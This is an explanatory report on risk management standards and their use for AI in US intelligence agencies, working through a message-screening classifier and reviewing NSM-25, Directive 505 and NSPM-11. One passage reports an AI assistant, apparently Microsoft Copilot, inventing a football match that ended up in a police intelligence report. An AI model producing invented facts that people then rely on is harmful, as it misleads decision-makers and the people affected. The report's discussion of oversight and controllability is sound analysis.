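# Risk management frameworks from high-stakes fields and how they apply to AI

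## What is a risk management framework?

A risk management framework is the set of rules, roles and routines an organisation uses to decide which risks to accept, which to reduce, and who is accountable for those decisions. Nuclear operators, airlines, banks, hospitals and cybersecurity teams all use them. Most of these frameworks share a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, then starting again when something changes. Since 2023, standards bodies have adapted that cycle to artificial intelligence, most prominently in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These frameworks are especially relevant to American intelligence agencies because a June 2026 presidential memorandum rescinded the earlier framework for AI in national security and ordered replacements.

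The word "framework" has a narrow sense and a loose one. The narrow sense comes from *Risk management* (2018), a general standard better known as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it. In that standard, the "process" is the cycle of assessing and treating risks, and the "framework" is the set of arrangements that make the process part of ordinary decisions: commitment from top management, named responsibilities, a budget and periodic review. In the loose sense, the framework includes the process. Most people use the word this way, as does *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's handbook for its own departments, last updated in June 2025. Still, the narrow sense helps describe a common failure. An organisation can fill in every form the process requires and have no working framework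 if nobody with the power to stop a project reads the forms.

### The basic terms

Suppose a three-year-old is coming to stay with her grandparents, who have a garden pond. The pond is a **hazard**, a source of possible harm, and the **harm** would be her drowning. The standard reference for these terms is *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. Its definition of harm covers injury to people and damage to their health, to property or to the environment.

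**Likelihood** is the chance that the harm happens. Guide 51 divides it into three parts: how often the child is exposed to the hazard (how much time she spends in the garden), how often the dangerous event occurs (she falls in), and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. A grandfather sitting beside the pond changes only the third part, by making her much less likely to drown if she falls in.

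**Severity** is how bad the harm would be. Product-safety officials grade it in bands. A lexicon from the British regulator OPSS describes a four-band scale, based largely on whether the victim can recover, that runs from injuries needing only first aid to death. Risk depends on both likelihood and severity. The child is far more likely to sting herself on the nettles by the pond than to drown in it, but drowning is the greater risk because the harm is so much worse.

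A **safeguard**, which many standards call a "control", is anything that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The couple could fill the pond with gravel, put a fence around it, or tell the child to keep away. ISO/IEC rank these options in that order, from most to least preferred. A design change such as filling the pond tends to keep working, whereas fences fail or people get past them, and people ignore instructions. The risk that remains after the safeguards are in place is the **residual risk**. If the couple put up a fence, for example, a visitor might still leave the gate open.

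The last element is the **risk threshold**, the level of risk above which the couple will not go ahead without doing more. They might decide, for example, that she stays only if she cannot reach the water alone. They should set this rule before the visit, because once the suitcases are packed they may be tempted to play down a gap in the fence. The ISO/IEC guide calls the level of risk that people accept "tolerable risk" and defines safety as freedom from any risk that is not tolerable, so a product that is safe by this definition can still hurt someone. Because people often take "safe" to mean free of all risk, the guide recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

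### Two definitions of risk

So far this report has used Guide 51's definition of risk, the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". ISO 31000 instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. If the grandparents' objective is a happy visit, their risk under this definition includes the chance that frogs move into the pond and delight the child.

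The difference determines whose losses go into the calculation. Suppose an AI tool picks out names from intercepted messages for analysts to consider for a terrorist watchlist. In this invented example, 100 people in a population of one million have real links to a terrorist group. Without the tool, analysts find 50 of them and also list 20 innocent people. With it, they find 90 but list 400 innocent people.

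An agency whose stated objective is to find terrorists finds 40 more suspects with the tool, while the 380 extra mistakes take up some staff time and require a few letters. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the net effect on its objectives is positive, so the agency adopts the tool. Under the Guide 51 definition, the analyst starts with the harm to innocent travellers. Their chance of being listed has risen from about 20 in a million to about 400 in a million, and a listing may mean no flights and no visa. If the threshold was 50 in a million, the agency cannot use the tool until someone reduces the errors. Conversely, a tool that writes useless summaries of public news articles may be acceptable under Guide 51 because it harms nobody, yet still be a poor risk under ISO 31000 for the agency that paid for it.

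Both verdicts involve some judgement. If an agency wrote "list no innocent people" into its objectives, the two answers would be closer. Someone applying Guide 51 could argue that terrorists whom the agency misses also kill people, and the guide does allow fitness for purpose and cost to affect what is tolerable. The two standards would still disagree about who sets the threshold. Under ISO 31000, an organisation's leaders decide how much risk it may take, and of what type, which *The Orange Book* calls "risk appetite". In Guide 51, tolerable risk depends on "the current values of society", which the agency does not choose.

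Intelligence chiefs tend to talk in the first of these languages. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, on waiting for a risk-free approach to new technology: "It doesn't exist." Guide 51 likewise holds that every product carries some residual risk. But Ratcliffe concludes that the agency has to move fast because delay would harm its mission, whereas a Guide 51 analysis would need to identify who bears the risk in the meantime.

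Standards for AI divide in the same way. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* groups several of them into an "organisational" camp, which includes the two main ISO/IEC documents on AI, and a "product safety" camp, which includes the European Union's AI Act. The Act also counts interference with people's fundamental rights as harm. The paper places NIST in the organisational camp, even though NIST's formula for risk, the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, reads much more like Guide 51's. It recommends assessing both kinds of harm because one fault often causes both. For example, a system that processes personal data unlawfully exposes its owner to legal costs and violates other people's privacy.

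### Four kinds of document

People call all sorts of documents "frameworks", and it helps to know what happens to an organisation that ignores one.

An organisation faces no penalty for not following voluntary guidance. ISO 31000, for example, is published as guidelines, which any organisation may tailor as it likes. The British edition includes a warning that compliance does not confer immunity from legal obligations.

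A management system standard is easier to enforce, because an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it and customers can require the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is such a standard for AI. Certification confirms that the organisation runs the standard's processes, such as assigning responsibility for AI and reviewing its risks. It does not show that any particular model is safe, though buyers may well assume it does.

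A product-safety standard deals with a particular product. ISO 14971, for medical devices, belongs to a family of safety standards that build on Guide 51, according to Matrix Requirements' *Risk Management under the AI Act*. For some of these standards, the drafting committee identifies the hazards and gives manufacturers a list of requirements. The others, including ISO 14971, require the manufacturer to identify the hazards of its own product and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits products too varied for any committee to foresee, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer's honesty and imagination.

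The fourth kind is binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system. The Act often uses broad terms such as "effective" human oversight and "appropriate" data, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that European standards bodies have the job of turning these into steps an engineer can follow. A voluntary standard can therefore become the usual way to comply with a law. *The Orange Book* is also a hybrid, since its main principles are mandatory for British government departments, but a department may deviate from them if it explains why.

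The AI Act does not cover systems used only for national security. American intelligence agencies get their binding rules from statutes, presidential directives and their own leadership. In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates these agencies, was developing a policy framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

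### AI in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read, so one use of AI is triage, or sorting material by how much it deserves a human's attention. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. Its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, expects AI to speed up evaluations that now take days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Translation is an older use. An NSA programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, and Ewbank (2024) describes similar work at the CIA. The CIA also has a platform named OSIRIS, which uses language models to summarise public material such as news and social media and has a chatbot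 for analysts' questions.

Drafting is a newer use of AI in intelligence work. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. He also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human took part in the writing. The NSA has been trying out Mythos, an advanced model from the AI company Anthropic, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI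 models, top official says* (2026).

Mistakes in intelligence analysis can have far-reaching effects. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for two British intelligence bodies, points out that governments authorise military action or emergency measures at home partly on the basis of intelligence assessments. It cites the official review of British intelligence before the Iraq war, which found that key judgements had not reflected how limited the underlying evidence was. AI did not cause that failure, but it could make the same failure easier. If developers tune a triage tool too closely to familiar patterns, it may keep selecting the same kinds of message and overlook others that matter. Analysts would struggle to notice because they would never see the missing messages. The study also stresses that analysts who cannot get through the data without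 AI will miss threats too.

In October 2025, for example, the British force West Midlands Police gave a local safety group a written report on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited a 2023 match against West Ham United that never took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that the chief constable denied any use of AI, while another interviewee traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The invented match did not cause the original decision to bar the visiting fans, which the group had made eight days earlier. Most of the other errors Cooke lists were exaggerations of real events, and he attributes part of the force's case to confirmation bias. But the group planned to use the report to reconsider the ban, and some of the report's contents had never passed through the force's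 own intelligence staff, so the AI error got through a check that people had already weakened.

The other harm falls on the people being watched. According to the Brennan Center, an American civil-liberties group, US security agencies are seeking to use AI in deciding whom to put under surveillance, place on a watchlist, search at the border, or even target with lethal force. Watchlist errors can harm people with or without AI. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, covers 289 watchlist-related complaints that American citizens, nationals and permanent residents filed between December 2021 and September 2023. Officials removed 88 of these people from the list and moved 9 to a less restrictive part of it. They found that another 21 had never been on the list but had suffered from a mistaken match, and they made no change for the remaining 171.

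That is not an error rate for the watchlist, because some of the 88 may have met the criteria when officials first listed them, and the figures leave out everyone who never complained. Many listed people may never complain, because the government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that a person is on the list. PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025) notes that those who do contest a listing have trouble answering the evidence because much of it is classified. If an agency's new AI tool were adding innocent people to such a list, complaints might not reveal the problem for a long time.

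## How does the cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risk work?

Complaints come after the harm, if at all, so an agency needs a way to look for risks beforehand. ISO 31000 describes a general-purpose process for doing this. It begins with scope and criteria, which are the boundaries of the exercise and the rules for judging its results. Identification, analysis and evaluation, together called "risk assessment", come next, followed by treatment. Monitoring, consultation and recording continue throughout.

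ISO expects organisations to return to earlier steps whenever they learn something new, although people usually draw the steps in a line. The 2018 edition emphasises this more than the 2009 edition did. A third edition is being prepared, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

To illustrate each step's inputs and outputs, suppose an agency wants a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to screen 10,000 intercepted messages a day. On average, 5 of them matter. Analysts will read every message the classifier flags, and nobody will read the rest.

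### Scope and criteria

This step uses the agency's objectives, legal obligations and resources to set a boundary and thresholds for the later steps. Here the boundary might include the classifier and the analysts who read its output, but not what other agencies do with the analysts' reports. One threshold allows the system to miss at most 12 important messages a year. The other allows it to flag at most 250 messages a day, because the analysts have no time for more.

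ISO asks organisations to settle in advance how they will define and measure likelihood, and to consider time. These definitions can determine whether a system meets a limit. A system that averages 11 misses a year would meet a limit of 12 on the long-run average, but by chance alone it would break a limit of 12 on each year's count in about three years out of ten. The agency in this example means the long-run average.

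### Identification

Analysts and engineers now list what could go wrong, why, and what would follow. They don't need numbers yet. The classifier might miss a message because the sender used slang missing from its training data, or because the sender knew about the screening and worded the message to evade it. It might flag so many harmless messages that analysts start to skim. Each false alarm also exposes somebody's private message to a government reader, which harms that person whether or not the agency's objectives mention such harm. ISO tells organisations to include risks whose sources they do not control, so the list should also cover, for example, a change to a messaging company's file format that garbles the text.

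All the later steps depend on this list, since nobody will estimate or treat a risk that is missing from it. ISO recommends considering the limits of the available knowledge and the biases of the people involved, which is sound advice but hard to act on. The list also goes out of date, especially when there is a human opponent. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers information security, uses the term "threat shifting" for when attackers respond to safeguards by waiting, picking a softer target, spending more or changing their method. For example, an attacker who learns that the agency screens text might switch to voice notes.

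### Analysis

Analysis means estimating the size of each risk on the list and how much confidence that estimate deserves. Suppose that in tests the classifier catches 98% of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then miss 2% of the 5 messages that matter each day, which is 0.1 a day, or about 36 a year. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,995, or about 100 a day, so analysts would read roughly 20 harmless messages for each one that matters.

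The 98% measures how well the classifier performs, not how much risk it poses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do, and that a capability score is only an input to a risk model. The output should be in units of harm and likelihood. If 50 important messages arrived each day instead of 5, the classifier would have the same score but miss about 365 a year.

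A count of misses is also an imperfect measure of harm. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that an event occurs and the chance that it then does damage. The agency using the classifier can test how often it misses a message, but has little basis for estimating how often a miss lets an attack go ahead, so it bases its threshold on misses. This is practical, but a missed message about a bomb plot then counts the same as a missed lunch invitation between two suspects.

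ISO also lists sensitivity and confidence among the things to analyse. Suppose the 98% comes from a test on 500 important messages, of which the classifier missed 10. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate then runs from about 1% to 3.6%, or roughly 18 to 67 misses a year.

### Evaluation

Evaluation compares these estimates with the criteria to decide whether more action is needed. The classifier flags about 105 messages a day, well within the limit of 250, so the agency doesn't need to do anything more about the number of flags. The estimated misses are three times the threshold of 12, and even the low end of their range, 18, exceeds it.

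More testing would probably not change that verdict. This matters because ISO allows further analysis at this point, which is an easy way to put off a decision. The agency could also do nothing further, keep its existing safeguards, consider treatment or reconsider its objectives.

### Treatment

ISO lists seven options for treatment, most of which fit under four headings: avoid, reduce, share and accept. (The odd one out is taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, which makes sense only because ISO 31000 counts good effects as risk too.)

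Avoiding a risk means not starting the activity, or stopping it. Without the classifier, the agency would have enough analysts to read only 250 of its 10,000 messages a day, so it would miss far more. Reducing a risk can mean removing its source, making the event less likely or limiting the consequences. For example, the agency could store unflagged messages for a few months, so that an analyst who later learns a suspect's name can search for what the classifier missed. Sharing a risk usually means using contracts or insurance, which can spread a financial loss but do little about a missed warning. Accepting a risk should be an informed decision, so whoever accepts it needs to know how large it is. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* has almost the same list, but omits removing the source and puts the options under evaluation.

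The agency decides to run a second check on every message the classifier does not flag. In tests, this check catches 70% of the messages that matter. If it also catches 70% of the classifier's misses, the number of missed messages falls from about 36 a year to about 11, just inside the threshold.

That condition may well not hold, because the 70% is the rate for important messages in general. The agency needs the rate for messages the classifier has already missed, which are likely to be the hard ones. The two rates match only if the tools' errors are independent. If developers trained both tools on the same data, both may fail on the same slang. Suppose half of the classifier's misses are in a dialect that the second check never recognises, and it catches 70% of the other half. The agency then misses about 24 messages a year, twice its threshold. Engineers call it a common-cause failure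 when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Even a slight overlap would matter here, because catching 67% of the misses instead of 70% would bring the total back to the threshold of 12.

The agency could look for this problem by running the second check on the classifier's known misses. But its test produced only 10 misses, and a result of 7 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agency would need far more examples to say with any confidence that it was under the threshold.

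ISO warns that treatment can introduce new risks. If the second check also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages it reads, it adds about 99 false alarms a day. The total of about 204 flagged messages is still within the limit of 250, but over a year analysts would read about 36,000 more harmless messages, many of them private, to find about 26 that matter. Someone has to decide whether finding those 26 justifies reading the others, and neither threshold helps much with that decision.

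Treatment produces a plan and an estimate of the residual risk. In ISO's version, the plan lists the reasons for the choice, the people accountable, the resources, the timing and the performance measures. The agency then compares the residual risk with its criteria, as before, and adds treatment if the risk is still too high.

### Monitoring, consultation and records

In monitoring, the agency reviews results from the running system and can return to any earlier step. Monitoring is difficult in this example because nobody sees the missed messages. If analysts read a random 200 unflagged messages a day and both checks worked as planned, they would find a missed message about once every four and a half years.

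A better method is to plant test messages whose importance the agency already knows. If it plants 10 a day, the two checks together should miss about 22 a year, enough to show whether performance is getting much worse. However, planted messages tend to resemble threats the agency has seen before, so they may reveal little about how well the checks catch new ones.

ISO calls for consultation at every step, to bring in different kinds of expertise and the views of people the risk affects. An intelligence agency can hardly consult the people whose messages it intercepts, but lawyers, privacy officials and outside overseers could represent some of those people's interests. This would be most useful while the agency is still setting its thresholds.

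Records preserve the assumptions, so a new manager two years later should be able to find out that the limit of 12 was an average and that the estimate of 11 misses assumed that errors were independent. ISO also asks organisations to record any risk they cannot treat adequately and keep it under review.

### The same steps under other names

Other standards follow much the same sequence but name the steps differently. NIST's guide SP 800-30 covers only risk assessment. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, covers a device from design to disposal. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides safety risk management into three parts. ISO/IEC 23894, whose British edition is BSI's *Information technology* (2024), keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance on AI where needed.

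| ISO 31000 | NIST SP 800-30 | ISO 14971 | Aviation (ICAO) | ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Prepare for assessment | Risk management plan | No separate step | Scope, context and criteria |
| Risk identification | Identify threat sources, threat events and vulnerabilities | Risk analysis (identification of hazards and hazardous situations) | Hazard identification | Risk identification |
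| Risk analysis | Determine likelihood, impact and risk | Risk analysis (risk estimation) | Safety risk assessment | Risk analysis |
| Risk evaluation | No separate step | Risk evaluation | Safety risk assessment | Risk evaluation |
| Risk treatment | Outside the guide | Risk control; evaluation of overall residual risk | Safety risk mitigation | Risk treatment |
| Monitoring and review | Maintain assessment | Production and post-production activities | Safety performance management | Monitoring and review |
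| Communication and consultation | Communicate and share results | No separate step | No separate step | Communication and consultation |
| Recording and reporting | Risk assessment report | Risk management file | No separate step | Recording and reporting |
| **Thinnest part** | Treatment, which is in another NIST guide | Criteria, because makers choose the acceptable levels | Scope and criteria | Evaluation, at less than a page |

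The table omits analysis, the least detailed part of ISO 31000. ISO lists factors to consider but leaves the techniques to a companion standard, IEC 31010.

Fields use the names of these steps differently, which can mislead people who move between them. A medical-device engineer who has finished a "risk analysis" has already identified the hazards, whereas a colleague using ISO 31000 treats identification as a separate, earlier step. A security team that completes every task in NIST's guide has ranked its risks by priority but has not yet chosen what to do about them. NIST has also matched ISO/IEC 23894 to the four functions of its own AI framework, and found no counterpart in that framework for communication and consultation.

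The standards give little help with deciding how much risk is too much. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify levels. In BSI's edition of the AI standard, identification takes up about three pages and evaluation takes up less than one.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Many of the risks on the agency's list will have no test data. Organisations often assess such risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They place each risk in a cell whose colour shows its priority. Green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe how the UK's National Risk Register uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*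 (2021), matrices have become so common that everyone uses them without question.

Critics had in fact been questioning them for years. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and showed that they can give a smaller risk the higher rating. To see how, take a matrix with three bands on each side. A yearly likelihood below 10% is low, 10% to 50% is medium, and anything above that is high. Severity is the number of people wrongly placed on a watchlist: fewer than 10 is low, 10 to 100 is medium, and more is high. A risk that is medium on both scales is yellow, while one with low likelihood and medium severity is green. Now consider two faults in a watchlist system:

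| | Chance per year | People wrongly listed | Expected number per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 11% | 11 | 1.2 | Yellow |
| Fault B | 9% | 90 | 8.1 | Green |

Fault B does almost seven times as much expected harm, yet it gets the lower priority.

The bands cause the problem because they give neighbouring cells overlapping ranges. The yellow cell covers 1 expected victim a year (10% of 10) to 50 (50% of 100), and the green cell next to it covers anything up to 10. No choice of colours can therefore rank every pair correctly, and narrower bands reduce the overlap but don't remove it. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

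Matrices do even worse when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose we score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and the two scores add up to 0.8 for every risk in a group. A simple matrix rates a risk "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" otherwise. A risk that scores 0.4 on both scales is rated low and has a product of 0.16, while one that scores 0.7 and 0.1 is rated medium and has a product of only 0.07. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because the product is above 0.15 for every low-rated risk in the group and at most 0.15 for every medium-rated one. Tossing a coin would work better, hence Cox's phrase "worse than useless". Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the paper, notes that such mixtures of risks are quite common. One would expect them in a field that has already worked to make its worst accidents rare.

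Users also introduce errors. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells representing less risk than yellow ones. Even with consistent colours, users must put a risk on the border between two bands into one of them, and NIST cautions that this choice can significantly change the risk's priority.

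Defenders of matrices often accept much of this. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, argues that a matrix gets people talking, keeps a workshop on track and directs decision-makers to the highest priorities. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also concedes that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. Replying to Cox and other critics, Talbot objects that they study the matrix in isolation from its inputs, which he compares to judging how people use a drug from a laboratory study of its lethal dose.

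A little evidence supports him. Incheon airport in South Korea uses a matrix that describes severity in terms of casualties, equipment costs and operational losses such as airport closure. According to ICAO's account, which comes from an airports' association, this approach improved safety culture and made ground handlers more careful. But the account covers only one airport, and it attributes the improvement to showing people the costs, which a plain list could also do.

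Poor data are a better reason to use a matrix. NIST provides coarse scales partly so that early assessments need not be more detailed than the available information can justify. If nobody can tell whether a fault has a 5% or a 30% chance of occurring, an estimate of 11% adds nothing. Some of the errors Cox identified also matter less when data are poor, because nobody could have ranked the risks reliably anyway. This argument weakens as data improve, and it does not justify using a matrix that ranks rare, severe risks and common, mild ones in the wrong order.

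The agency already has data on missed messages, and a matrix would discard most of that data. If the top likelihood band is "more than once a year", then 36, 24 and 11 misses all fall in the same cell, and the agency cannot tell from the matrix whether the second check has brought the number of misses under the threshold. A matrix would be more useful for the other risks on the agency's list, such as garbled files and analysts who skim, as a quick way to choose which to estimate properly next.

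## What do intelligence agencies now require of their AI?

A US agency that wanted to run the message classifier from the previous section would also have to follow its own government's rules on AI. As of December 2026, it is unclear exactly what those rules are. In October 2024 the White House banned some national security uses of AI and set minimum practices for others. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence issued an AI directive to all the intelligence agencies. President Trump then rescinded the White House rules in June 2026 and ordered replacements. The directive probably still applies, but it takes its minimum practices from the rescinded rules.

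### The 2024 framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It set out how agencies should use AI in national security while protecting civil liberties, privacy and safety (White House, 2024). The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI in "national security systems", the legal term for the government's classified, military and intelligence computer systems.

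The framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had rigorously tested the system and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates. It could also issue an intelligence report based solely on AI output if the report carried a clear enough warning.

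A second category, "high-impact" AI, was allowed with extra precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to interests such as national security, civil liberties or safety. The framework listed activities that agencies should presume to be high-impact. One was classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist, so the watchlist tool from the first section would have qualified. Another was producing finished analysis with AI alone, so the intelligence report that the CIA announced in April 2026 would probably have qualified too, if Semafor was right that no human took part in the writing.

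The message classifier is a harder case. Analysts never see the 99% of messages it doesn't flag, so its output is the only basis for leaving those messages unread. But it does not label anyone a terrorist, and an official who wanted to avoid the paperwork could argue that analysts make all the decisions that matter. The framework required agencies to check each use of AI against the definition, which left this judgement to the agency that wanted the tool.

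For high-impact uses, the White House set about a dozen minimum practices, most of which correspond to steps in the ISO cycle. An agency had to write a risk and impact assessment that covered the tool's purpose, its likely benefits, how it could fail and the quality of its data. It had to test the tool in realistic conditions, train the operators, guard against overreliance and keep monitoring the results. Reviewers from outside the development team also had to evaluate the tool "to the extent practicable".

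The assessment ended with a comparison of benefits and risks, and the agency was not supposed to use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the unmitigated risks. This is a much looser test than a risk threshold. In the watchlist example, the tool found 40 more suspects and listed 380 more innocent people, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether that was worth it. A limit of 50 wrongful listings per million people would have decided the question. A single limit would hardly have suited border checks, biological research and malicious software, but the document could have required each agency to set its own limits before testing began.

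An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Officers could not delegate this power or use it to waive the prohibitions, and they had to report each waiver to the head of their department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

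British departments have a similar freedom under *The Orange Book*, but the American framework specified who could deviate, for how long and who had to be told. Still, the term "unacceptable impediment" is broad, and officers could renew a waiver every year without limit. The Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers annually, but the public would not necessarily have learned what they were for.

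### Directive 505

*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), relied on this framework. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. John Beieler, the intelligence community's AI chief, had told The Washington Times (2024) that the rules were meant to last regardless of who was in charge. The new administration made technical amendments to reflect its orders against diversity programmes, but left the references to NSM-25 in place.

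The directive requires a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, which already had one, and for each agency. The community's officer must establish a common AI risk management framework that every agency must use. The framework must include at least the use restrictions and minimum practices from the 2024 documents. Agencies may waive the minimum practices, but they must tell the community's officer within three days of issuing or renewing a waiver, and ODNI's civil liberties officer can then see the waiver. Free public chatbots are exempt from the rest of the directive if agencies use them unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, but the common framework still applies to them.

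Each agency must also enter its AI models in a central registry, with separate registries for the most closely held ones. This could help agencies identify common-cause failures. Suppose six agencies have built tools on the same commercial model and one discovers that the model mistranslates a dialect. If the registry entries are detailed enough, the other five can find out that their tools have the same problem. The community's chief AI officer decides what the entries contain.

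The requirement for audits is weaker. Agencies must periodically audit their own AI for performance and compliance, but the directive requires only that their own staff can review and verify the results. By contrast, a company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 has to satisfy an outside auditor. Each agency also decides how often to test for unexpected shifts in performance (drift). An agency with a fast-changing target and a small budget has a reason to test less often than it should.

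ODNI requires agencies to give the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of some planned changes to AI systems. For example, the NSA must give notice before replacing a translation model whose output the CIA relies on if the change could seriously disrupt the CIA's work. If only NSA analysts use a tool, the NSA must give notice only when a change could harm a function the NSA performs for the whole community. Agencies must report unexpected changes as soon as practicable. The 30-day rule works only when someone predicts the harm, so an update that its engineers wrongly believe to be harmless would go ahead without notice.

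The directive's most unusual rule addresses leaks of classified data. A model can absorb such data in training or in use and later repeat it to someone not authorized to see it. Each agency's chief AI officer must decide whether a model has a "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data it was exposed to. If it does, its output must carry the highest classification and tightest restrictions that apply to any of that data, unless existing classification guidance justifies something else. The agency must also run the model on computers approved for that level.

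Suppose an agency trains a model on a million Secret reports and one Top Secret report. If the model could repeat its training data, everything it writes is Top Secret by default, even a summary of a newspaper article, so nobody with only a Secret clearance can use it. This gives agencies a good reason to keep their most sensitive data out of widely used models. But they also have an incentive to conclude that a model cannot leak its training data, even if it might, and the officer who makes that decision works for the agency that wants to use the model. The directive tells the intelligence community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines for the decision.

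Agency staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Recipients of intelligence data should be told if AI produced or substantially influenced it, for example with a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent this. Agencies follow an older directive, number 503, for the security of computer systems in general.

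Directive 505 also made some older advice compulsory. Agencies must now build safeguards for civil liberties and privacy into their AI, including adherence to the intelligence community's ethics guidance. The community released its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* and a longer companion guide in July 2020. It described the principles as general norms to guide staff on whether and how to use AI, and said that they did not override any law or policy. According to Intelligence Community News' *IC releases AI framework*, John Ratcliffe approved the principles as Director of National Intelligence. He now runs the CIA and wants it to take "smart risks" with AI.

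### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11*, which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the 2024 framework, because that was NSM-25's companion document. The new policy has four "pillars".

The first is adoption, meaning agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff without delay. The second is adaptation. Agencies are to start with commercial or open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

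The third pillar, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to go through testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a system that Americans depend on for their missions, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This should protect agencies from a supplier's surprise updates, which Directive 505 can do little about. But it would also prevent a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model from switching the system off on its own.

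Agencies must enforce all this through their contracts. They must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. NSPM-11 also allows waivers of up to a year, but their purpose is to let an agency keep working with such a company when national security requires it.

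Under the fourth pillar, accountability, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Their use of AI must comply with the Constitution and privacy laws, and agency heads remain responsible for making sure it does.

The White House also defined the four properties in the assurance pillar. The last column below applies them to the message classifier.

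| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | What it would mean for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It keeps catching 98% of important messages of the kinds in its tests |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions | It still catches them when suspects change their slang |
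| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Engineers can make it put bomb plots ahead of smuggling |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Analysts can find out what it misses and fix it |

Controllability would be the hardest to achieve here, because nobody reads the messages that the classifier misses.
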